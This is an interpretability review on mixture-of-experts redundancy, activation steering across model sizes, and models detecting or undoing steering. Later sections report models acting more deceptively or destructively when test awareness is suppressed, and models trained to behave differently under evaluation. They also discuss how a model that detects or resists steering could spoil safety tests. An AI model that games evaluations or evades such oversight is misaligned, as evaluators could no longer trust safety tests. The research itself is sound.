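Many of the largest current models use a mixture-of-experts design. A layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. This leaves a lot of the model's capacity idle at any given moment.

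In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Silencing seven of those eight lowered the probability of the correct next token by no more than about 8% on average in the early and middle layers they tested, and by about 35% in the last layer.

This could reflect strong compensation in the earlier layers, but the experts there also contribute less. Silencing one expert in the last layer changed the residual stream 41 times as much as silencing one in the first. Silencing equal numbers of experts therefore did very unequal damage, a problem Gupta and colleagues avoided by matching the deficit. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) leaves the same uncertainty. Removing one expert that the router had chosen did not reliably harm the concept associated with it, and the study says only that the model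 may have compensated.

The evidence of compensation is clearer when developers permanently delete an expert. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how the router then gives more weight to the remaining experts it had selected and adds the next-best expert to replace the deleted one. Unlike the counterweights in ordinary models, that replacement was inactive before the deletion.

How well the remaining experts compensate for a removed one depends on their outputs. Suppose a layer averages three experts whose outputs are 8, 3 and 10, which gives 7. Removing the first expert changes the average only slightly, to 6.5. If the third expert's output were −10 instead, removing the first would change the average from about 0.3 to −3.5, so the other two would not compensate for its loss.

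Song and Zheng used this idea to choose which experts to delete from several recent models, without retraining the models. The table gives average scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and other skills.

| Model | Intact | 25% of experts deleted | 50% of experts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.8 | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.6 | 62.1 | 58.7 |

These scores reflect both spare capacity and compensation, because the method is designed to delete experts that contribute little or that others can replace. They also depend on choosing those experts carefully. When the researchers instead deleted the half of GLM's experts that the router used least often, its score fell to 27.9.

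Some experts are much harder to replace. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that these models depend heavily on a very small number of experts. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) traced this to individual weights in one model, Qwen3-MoE. Setting the super weights in three of its experts to zero made its text incoherent, but similar changes to three other mixture-of-experts models did not. Wesel suggests that the way Qwen3-MoE was trained lets its experts specialise more, so fewer of them duplicate each other's knowledge. Testing this would require training large models in both ways, which Wesel considered too expensive. If Wesel is right, the effect of losing part of a model depends on how its developers spread work among its experts, and a larger model could be more or less fragile than a smaller one.

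## Whether steering weakens with model size

On the sentence about Mary and John, larger Pythia models compensated for less of the damage from ablating retrieval heads. This compensation won't necessarily counteract steering, because ablation removes a signal and steering usually adds one. If it did, larger models should be easier to steer, at least on that task. Direct comparisons of steering in small and large models are more informative, but their results disagree.

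### From removing a signal to adding one

A component that switched on only when another one failed would do nothing about an added signal. A counterweight should respond in both cases, because it opposes a signal in proportion to the signal's strength. If researchers pushed one of the models in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* towards calling a true statement false, its counterweights would oppose the original answer less, which would cancel part of the push. Within the range where that study's straight-line law holds, the size of this response depends on γ, the component's sensitivity to the signal:

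change in the counterweight's contribution = γ × change in dose

A counterweight would therefore cancel a fixed share of a push. If all the counterweights together cancelled 60% of it, steering would be weaker, but researchers could restore the full effect by making the vector 2.5 times as strong, provided the text stayed coherent. But beyond a dose of −1 the responses level off, so counterweights should cancel a smaller share of a very strong push.

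This inference comes from experiments on single neurons and might not hold for steering vectors. Some later components are relays, which would amplify the push. In all four models, components also responded more strongly when their input weights lined up with what the core neurons wrote (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the counterweights might do little to oppose a steering vector that pointed in a different direction. Researchers also can't predict the response to a vector by adding up the responses to its parts. In models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to weakening each one alone.

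Steering vectors are also often much larger than anything that occurs naturally, while the law holds only within the natural range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined function vectors, which are built from the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. It compared each vector with the natural difference between two prompts, one with correct worked examples and one with the same answers shuffled. The vector that made Llama translate English into Spanish was 26 times as long as the typical natural difference, and the one that made Qwen put verbs into the past tense was 77 times as long.

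These vectors produced 82% and 54% of the effect that Shih and colleagues got by copying in activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. The vectors had almost no effect when the researchers shrank them to the natural size. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, so other vectors may not need to be so large. But we can probably infer little from the counterweight law about steering with vectors of this size.

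Even if the inference holds, larger models don't necessarily resist steering more. Gupta and colleagues found that copy suppression heads subtract much less from the right name's score in larger Pythia models, so those heads might also offset less of the effect of a vector that raised a name's score. This is uncertain too, because the amount a head subtracts in the intact model doesn't show how much more it would subtract if the signal grew.

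### Six comparisons with different answers

Three studies each compared models within a single family and found that the larger ones were harder to steer. Ali and colleagues found this for refusal in Llama 2, and *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found it for factual errors in Gemma 3. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared two OLMo models and got better results from the smaller one.

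Three other papers found that larger models were at least as easy to steer. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered two Llama 3 models towards personality traits and safety-related behaviours such as seeking power. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models with features, and Billa steered five Pythia models towards one-word answers.

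| Study | Models | Measure | Strength | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 chat: 7B, 13B, 70B | Choice between refusing and complying | One strength, every layer | Smaller peak effect |
| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3, several sizes | Wrong factual answers; coding ability | Range of strengths | Narrower usable range |
| *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* | OLMo: 7B, 32B | Success, coherence and diversity | Range of strengths | Worse in 8 of 16 set-ups, better in 2, unclear in 6 |
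| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3: 8B, 70B | Choice of answers that fit a trait | −10 to +10 | Same peak effect, wider usable range |
| *Mind the Performance Gap* | Llama: 8B, 70B | Behaviour, coherence and accuracy | Set by an automatic method | Slightly larger effect, less damage |
| Billa | Pythia: 160M to 6.9B | Probability of a target word | Vector at its original length | Larger average effect than in the smallest model |

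The studies differ in almost everything except the basic technique, so counting how many support each conclusion would be misleading. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set the steering strength, where they added the vector and what they tried to change.

### The curve fitted to Llama 2

Ali and colleagues summarised their results with a formula for the peak effect, y, in a model with x billion parameters:

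y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, this gives 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.053 ≈ 0.208. The values for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models are 0.091 and 0.081. Almost the entire drop comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the fivefold increase from 13 to 70 billion reduces the effect by only 0.01.

Ali and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers to three models. A curve of this kind can pass through almost any three falling points as long as the fall slows down, so the close fit is no evidence that steering declines exponentially. The curve also gives impossible answers outside the range of the data. If y is the change in the share of questions the model refuses to answer, the predicted change exceeds 100 percentage points for any model with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters. For very large models, the curve levels off at 0.081, which would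 mean that steering never stops working, but that prediction comes from the shape of the formula and isn't evidence that steering will keep working.

The remaining evidence is three measurements of one behaviour, each smaller than the last. They suggest that a particular vector at a particular strength had less effect in the larger Llama 2 models. Ali and colleagues list stronger vectors, and vectors added at several layers, as future experiments.

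### Strength relative to the residual stream

Hao and colleagues varied the steering strength. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, steering increased the intended behaviour at strengths from 0 to +2 and reduced it beyond that, as the model began to produce gibberish. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it increased the behaviour at strengths up to +6. The peak effect was the same in both models, and they describe the larger model's graph as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's.

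If the larger model's graph is the smaller model's stretched by a factor of three, a strength of 1 in the larger model corresponds to about a third in the smaller one. A researcher who used a strength of 1 in both would see a smaller effect in the larger model and might conclude that it was harder to steer. This could explain at least part of the decline in Llama 2, but no one seems to have repeated the Llama 2 experiment with the strength adjusted for each model.

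The same reasoning weakens the claim that the 70-billion-parameter model was more robust. If c_min and c_max, the limits in the narrowing-window argument, rose by the same factor, the model's usable range is wider only in absolute terms.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a measure that avoids this problem:

relative strength = length of the added vector / average length of the residual stream at that layer

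A vector of length 10 has a relative strength of 0.2 in a stream of length 50, but only 0.07 in a stream of length 150. The raw coefficient c does not show this difference, which can be very large even among small models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that one method needed coefficients more than 20 times larger in a Qwen model and a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters than in a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

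Using the same relative strength wouldn't by itself make a comparison fair, because it could damage some models more than others. Raj therefore looked for the strength that changed each behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning, then tried each chosen strength on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen strengths still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. So a strength that looks safe on one set of questions can easily fail on another, and a small difference between two models' usable ranges may mean little. All four of Raj's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the same procedure would be a good way to compare models of different sizes.

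The evidence on how model size affects the damage from steering is inconsistent. Hao and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of steered answers, and coherence fell much faster in the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model as the steering strength increased. But they also gave both models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, at a strength of +2. With vectors made from 89 examples, the larger model's score fell by 8.4%, while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%. With vectors made from a single example, the larger model's score fell by 60% and the smaller model's by 31%. One would expect the opposite, since +2 is well inside the larger model's usable range and at the edge of the smaller model's.

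*Mind the Performance Gap* found that steering improved the larger model's behaviour more and reduced its accuracy and coherence less. Compared with prompting for the behaviour, steering improved the behaviour score by 0.36 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.46 in the 70-billion version. Accuracy fell by 19.9 percentage points in the smaller model and 13.5 in the larger one, and coherence fell by 52% and 21% respectively. Losing 13.5 points of accuracy would still be unacceptable for most uses.

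The OLMo study tried several steering strengths, so a single badly chosen strength is less likely to explain its results. Its overall score combined success, coherence and variety of answers, and the larger model scored lower in 14 of the 16 set-ups. The larger model's success rate alone was also lower on average. This is probably the best evidence that larger models can be harder to steer, although it compares only two models.

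### Linear accessibility

Billa's results are often more useful for predicting which concepts can be steered than for showing how model size affects steering. The main measure, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts that the model would answer correctly if it applied its output matrix at a given layer instead of after the last one. Billa counts a concept as steerable if its highest linear accessibility across layers is above 0.1. Billa measures the steering effect separately, as the largest rise in the probability of the target word when the steering vector is added.

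| Pythia model | Average peak accessibility | Concepts counted as steerable | Average steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

Billa reports that the average effect grew about 3.4 times from the smallest model to the largest. But the increase comes entirely from the step between the smallest model and the 410-million-parameter model, which already had an average effect of 0.038, slightly above that of the model 17 times its size. The number of "steerable" concepts rises with size until 2.8 billion parameters, but this counts concepts with accessible answers rather than concepts that responded to a steering vector.

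Accessibility and the steering effect are closely related in the larger models. Their rank correlation rose from 0.42 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.86 in the two largest. The relationship isn't perfect. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the answers to questions about even and odd numbers were fairly accessible, but steering them had almost no effect because the vector didn't point towards "odd".

The Pythia results are therefore good evidence that steering doesn't weaken sharply below 7 billion parameters, but weak evidence that it keeps improving. They can't show how well steering works in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

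### The choice of layer and settings

Whether steering works at all can depend on the layer where the vector is added. Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" when the correct answer was "London". Adding a steering vector at layer 13, the middle of the network, changed nothing. At layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" by saying it was in the heart of Paris. A trained classifier could separate the two sides of a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

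Ali and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both searched all the layers, so a poor choice of layer can't explain why their results disagree. Their best layers were also similar: about 40% of the way through Llama 2, layer 15 of 32 in the smaller Llama 3, and layer 29 of 80 in the larger one. Billa had to steer at much later layers for factual answers. The best layer seems to depend on the target, and steering may have to happen earlier for traits such as refusal than for a single word.

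Da Silva and colleagues found that steering worked more often when they tuned its settings. They tested function vectors on 11 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, and compared the steered models with the same models given five worked examples. With default settings, steering reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. When they also searched over strengths from 0.5 to 64 and over the number of attention heads used to build the vector, the figure rose to 52%.

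Some models worked best with weak vectors and others with strong ones, so a study that used one setting for every model would have underestimated how well steering works on many of them. Even after the search for better settings, steering fell short in almost half of the combinations of model and task. Poor settings explain many of steering's failures, but on some tasks it fell short on some models at every setting the researchers tried.

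### Facts, traits and consistent directions

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tested steering on Gemma 3 with an unusually demanding target. The author asked the models what type of bird a caracara is and tried to make them say "owl" instead of the correct answer, "falcon". The steering vector was made from a single pair of sentences, one ending in "owl" and the other in "hawk". At each steering strength, the author counted the answers that contained "owl" and checked the model's coding ability with five simple problems. Two more questions, about Australia's capital and planets, gave a similar pattern in the three smallest models.

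The author suspects that overriding a well-learned fact does more damage than changing a vague impression, such as whether the model is being tested. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) offers some support. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about them. If larger models learn more facts, and learn them more firmly, facts could become harder to override as models grow while traits remain easy to change.

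In Billa's Paris example, adding a vector at the right layer redirected well-known facts in models of 1 and 2 billion parameters, so firm knowledge doesn't always prevent steering. Repeating that experiment on a family that includes much larger models would be a better test than the caracara question, because it would build the vector from many example prompts and choose the layer by measurement instead of guessing. The steering method also matters. A commenter on the post reported that a different technique, which steers through the structure of the model's weights, showed no clear limit as Gemma 3 models grew from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

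For traits, success depends heavily on how consistently the examples differ. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured this with a ratio:

separation = (distance between the two groups' average activations)² / total variance within the two groups

One group of examples shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. If their averages are 4 apart and their variances add up to 32, separation is 4² / 32 = 0.5. Across 38 datasets and six models, separation had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength.

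The same property predicts steering success about equally well in small and large models of the same family. The correlation was 0.81 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.82 with 12 billion, and 0.81 for Qwen 3 with 4 billion and 0.77 with 14 billion. These correlations don't show whether larger models are easier to steer, because they would be the same if every concept became harder to steer by the same amount. If larger models separate concepts more cleanly, as some researchers expect, that would be a reason for optimism about steering them.

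A stronger steering vector wouldn't fix a badly separated concept. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. All seven moved behaviour the right way on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes this mainly to examples whose vectors point in different directions, not to differences in the vectors' lengths. When the direction is wrong for a question, increasing the strength makes the error worse. This failure can occur without a larger model or a network that counteracts the steering.

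### Chat training

Differences in training after pretraining may also explain the conflicting results. Billa's Pythia models had only been trained to predict text, while Ali and colleagues used Llama 2 models that Meta had further trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. In all three Llama 2 models, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it. Ali and colleagues suggest that training had already brought refusal close to its maximum, so a vector could add little more.

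Steering could also appear to weaken with size because larger models have less room to improve. If a small model refuses 70% of harmful requests and a larger one refuses 95%, steering can raise the refusal rate by at most 30 percentage points in the small model and 5 in the larger one, even if both respond to the vector in the same way. Comparing changes in the logits would reduce this problem, because logits have no upper limit.

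Chat training doesn't weaken every method, though. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, function vectors worked better on average after chat training. Comparing Pythia with Llama 2 changes the size, design, training and target at once, so a cleaner test would be to steer the base and chat versions of several model sizes in one family.

### Steering frontier models during tests

Steering works in practical tests on some of the largest models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 malicious instructions that made them dishonest or dismissive. All three of its steering methods restored better behaviour in both models, although the researchers had to search for suitable layers in each. The Llama result shows that steering does not generally fail at 70 billion parameters, at least for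 broad traits.

Developers of frontier models also use steering to make a model less aware that it is being tested. Anthropic tries to suppress the model's internal signs that it recognises a test, then checks whether its behaviour changes. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had become more aware of tests during later training, and features related to evaluations had become more active. Researchers steered with those features, and with vectors made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, but sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

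Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing the directions associated with test awareness made misaligned behaviour slightly more common, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. When Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three contrastive vectors, deception rose more than it had in earlier models, so the effect of steering was not disappearing from one generation to the next.

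The reason for the increase is less clear. The model may have been behaving well because it thought it was being watched, in which case steering revealed what it would do otherwise. But the vector may have carried other content, such as a general sense that caution was unnecessary, or it may have disrupted the model's judgement. Controls like Raj's, which compared each steering vector with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, could help separate these possibilities. If such vectors raised misaligned behaviour just as much, disruption would be the likelier explanation.

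Another test on Mythos Preview shows that steering a model to be calmer can have the unexpected side effect of making it more reckless. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card, describes how Anthropic steered the model with vectors for emotions and personality traits during tasks in which it sometimes took destructive actions. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more of these actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. The model's activations before destructive actions followed the same pattern without steering, which makes it less likely that the vectors merely damaged the model.

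Developers may come to depend more on this kind of steering. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, but the model didn't always put that awareness into words, so reading its output would miss some of it.

Suppressing test awareness may also be easier than making a model believe a false fact. It weakens an existing signal, which is closer to ablation than to adding something new, and it doesn't have to overcome strong knowledge of the right answer. That could explain why steering can work on Claude models far more capable than the Gemma models on which the caracara test failed.

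These tests can't show how steering changes with size, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts and each new model has different training. Anthropic's brief use of steering vectors in Claude Fable 5 doesn't show this either, because the backlash that Zvi Mowshowitz describes isn't evidence of whether the vectors worked.

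## Whether larger models notice and undo steering

A language model runs all its layers once to produce each token, which then becomes part of the input for the next run. Self-repair takes place within a single run, so only the layers after an intervention can respond to it. A steered model can also recover over the course of an answer, because its input includes what it has already written. If steering makes it write about cooking when the question was about closets, every layer can respond to those words on later runs, including the layers before the one where the steering vector is added.

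### Restarting in the middle of an answer

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* calls this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance. The researchers asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet. While a model answered, they added an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to its residual stream at every token. They left out features already active in the model's normal answers. Where the features had labels, they also left out the more abstract ones, which models struggle to recognise as out of place.

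For each feature, the researchers looked for the steering strength at which a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the steered model explicitly started again, with a phrase like "wait, that's not right".

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions pushed it off topic. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

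When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and scored higher than on its first attempt in about half of those, or 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved about as often (3.6%) when steered with vectors based on random Wikipedia articles, so the result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features.

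Telling models to stop and get back on track if they noticed themselves going off topic made restarts much more common. In Llama-3.3-70B, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share of responses that restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had a larger effect in larger models, but it may only have made them more likely to write the words of a restart, since each restart was about as likely to succeed as before. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but did not raise the success rate.

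The researchers also looked for features that contribute to restarts by comparing activations on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions. They found 26 candidates. Setting these to zero reduced the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas the rate was 7.9% when they zeroed random features that were equally active. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute, but most restarts happen without them. About half of them were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text. With the 26 features zeroed, the restart rate on 20 new questions fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, but this is a drop from only about 23 responses to 14.

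### Noticing the text or noticing the steering

A model might restart because it detects something odd in its activations, or just because it reads its own off-topic words. To find out which, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the steered model's off-topic answers and had the same model, without steering, continue them as its own.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the off-topic passage, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of responses, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to help.

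An experiment at Anthropic suggests why they might be rarer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended when Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to Claude's activations before the word appeared. Steering a model off topic may likewise make the model less likely to treat its off-topic text as a mistake.

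After a restart, the model still has to stay on topic while the steering continues. Recent on-topic text should help, because models tend to continue with the subject of the text before them. The study on steering resistance tested how much this tendency explains the model's ability to stay on topic, using 447 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved.

| Text written under steering | Average score |
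|---|---|
| Answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passages were as long as the model's own corrected text. They raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for a real restart, so on-topic context explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest might arise because the words of a correction help more than other on-topic text, or because some internal process counteracts the vector. Selection could also explain part of the gap, since the researchers chose restarts that had succeeded but didn't select the other continuations for quality.

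### Whether size explains the difference

The researchers say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Their models come from two families, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama is also a later version than the 8-billion one. Within the Gemma 2 family, explicit recovery stayed below 1% even at 27 billion parameters.

The researchers also steered the two models at different depths, adding the vector at layer 33 of 80 in the larger Llama and layer 19 of 32 in the smaller one. That left about 47 later layers in the larger model and 13 in the smaller. They chose layer 33 because it gave clearer examples of recovery than layer 50, where the sparse autoencoder had been trained. They suspect that steering earlier gives the model more opportunity to correct the disturbance. If so, some of the gap between the two models comes from the choice of layer.

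The count also leaves out silent recovery, in which a model drifts back to the question without saying so. Smaller models might do this more often than they restart. The researchers tried a second automatic judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. Responses it rated at least 8 out of 10 averaged only 3.3 from a human rater.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* treats recovery in Llama-3.3-70B as an early warning, because the model was already behind the best models when it came out in December 2024. A commenter reports anecdotally that Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic steered to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded. The post calls for better experiments on larger models. These would be worth doing, since one model that visibly recovers in 3.8% of responses is weak evidence for a trend.

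### Detecting an injected concept

To test whether a model can notice steering directly, researchers have to ask before the model's own text reveals it. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a vector for one of 50 words and asked whether they detected anything. A response counted only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

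Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models tested, but among the others, more capable models weren't reliably better. Models that had only been pretrained gave many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections. The models' sizes are unknown, so these results can't show whether size matters.

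The question also gave the models a strong hint. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the injected concept. Models steered during a safety test would normally get no hint.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives each model's highest rate across layers, counting only coherent responses.

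| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The larger model detected fewer injections, though the two models also differ in design and training. Both often detected that something was wrong without identifying what it was. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" about three quarters of the time.

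Some of these reports may come from a general tendency to say yes. At one of the layers where detection seemed most genuine, steering led Qwen to report in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, pushed it towards "yes" just as strongly when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater as when it was about injections. Comparing models of different sizes without accounting for this bias could make small models appear to have an ability they don't have.

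*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the models detect. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as injections too. When "prompt manipulation" was offered as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The models may be sensitive to anything unusual, rather than to changes in their activations. This is a good objection to calling the ability introspection, but it matters less for resistance to steering, since a model could correct a disturbance without knowing where it came from.

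Measured detection rates also depend on how willing a model is to report what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the process in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

1. By default, a group of features in later layers promotes the answer "no".
2. An injected concept activates other features soon after the point of injection.
3. These suppress the features that promote "no", which allows the model to report the injection.

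When the researchers removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at each stage of its training and found that it could distinguish injections from ordinary trials only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A larger model could therefore score higher because of how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

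Steering can also change a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pain state that affected what a model did. Researchers could still read the state from the model's activations where it formed its answer, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### Detection without resistance

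Developers can train models to detect steering much more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Two families included models of different sizes.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |
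| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |

Before training, the larger model was better at detecting injections in one family and worse in the other. After training, it detected more in both families, and none of the models gave false alarms. This is some of the best evidence that size helps, although it concerns how well models learn to detect steering, not whether they detect it unprompted. Model family also mattered, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 detected 90.8% of injections, more than the largest Llama.

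Training models to notice steering does not seem to have helped them resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five trained models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five were easier to steer than before the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers that matched the intended error rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The smallest increase was in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 24.2% to 28.6%.

The models trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer more often partly because they stayed fluent under strong steering. The original models often became incoherent, which doesn't count as giving that answer. Even without steering, the training raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%. A comparison with models fine-tuned on an unrelated task would help show how much of the extra vulnerability comes from learning to detect steering.

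Even so, the results show that detecting steering isn't enough for a model to resist it. In the trained Gemma model, later layers gradually rotated different injected vectors towards a shared direction, which the model used to report that it had detected something. Rivera and Africa think this signal isn't used to cancel the vector's effect on the rest of the answer. They suggest training models to answer correctly despite steering, which might produce the resistance that training them to report steering did not.

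### Blocking tampering and blocking safety tests

Resistance to steering could make models safer or less safe, depending on who steers them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* points out that a model cannot distinguish a helpful intervention from a hostile one. Someone with a copy of a model's weights might steer it towards harmful behaviour, and a model that returned to its normal behaviour partway through an answer would be less useful to them. But this protection is limited because the same person could also retrain the model or suppress the features that help it recover.

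Models that undo steering would be a problem for developers who use it in safety tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used a steering vector to make it act as if it were in real use. If a model undid this steering, it could return to its test behaviour and appear safer than it is. Evaluators would be warned only if the model explicitly restarted its answer rather than recovering silently.

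Detecting steering could spoil a test even if the model never resisted the steering. People who use a model through a chat window can't add vectors to its activations, so a model that noticed steering would have good reason to suspect it was being tested. The online post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises this concern about tests in which Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The post argues that if a model detects the intervention, evaluators can't know whether that affected the results.

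Evaluators might be able to avoid detection by building their steering vectors differently. Rivera and Africa's detectors responded to vectors similar to those used in training, but missed almost all vectors built with some other methods. Attackers could do the same to evade a model trained to report tampering.

The recovery seen in Llama-3.3-70B may also be less of a threat to these tests than it seems. The researchers steered the model towards concrete, irrelevant topics, which left obvious mistakes in the text. Suppressing a model's awareness of a test needn't produce any off-topic words, so there may be nothing to trigger a restart. No one has yet tested whether models also recover from safety-related steering. If they do, developers might be able to control this partly through prompts, since an instruction to self-monitor made restarts about four times as common. They could include that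 instruction when they want the model to resist tampering and leave it out when they need to steer.

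## What redundancy does to causal claims about circuits

Suppose a model completes the sentence about Mary and John using two attention heads, A and B, either of which can give the right answer alone. The score in this table is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| Heads removed | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who removed one head at a time would see no change and conclude that neither head matters, although the behaviour depends entirely on the two of them. Only the joint removal reveals this:

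interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B = 3 − 0 − 0 = 3

Makou and colleagues compare this problem to overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce an effect. The effect still occurs when any one of them is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses real causes.

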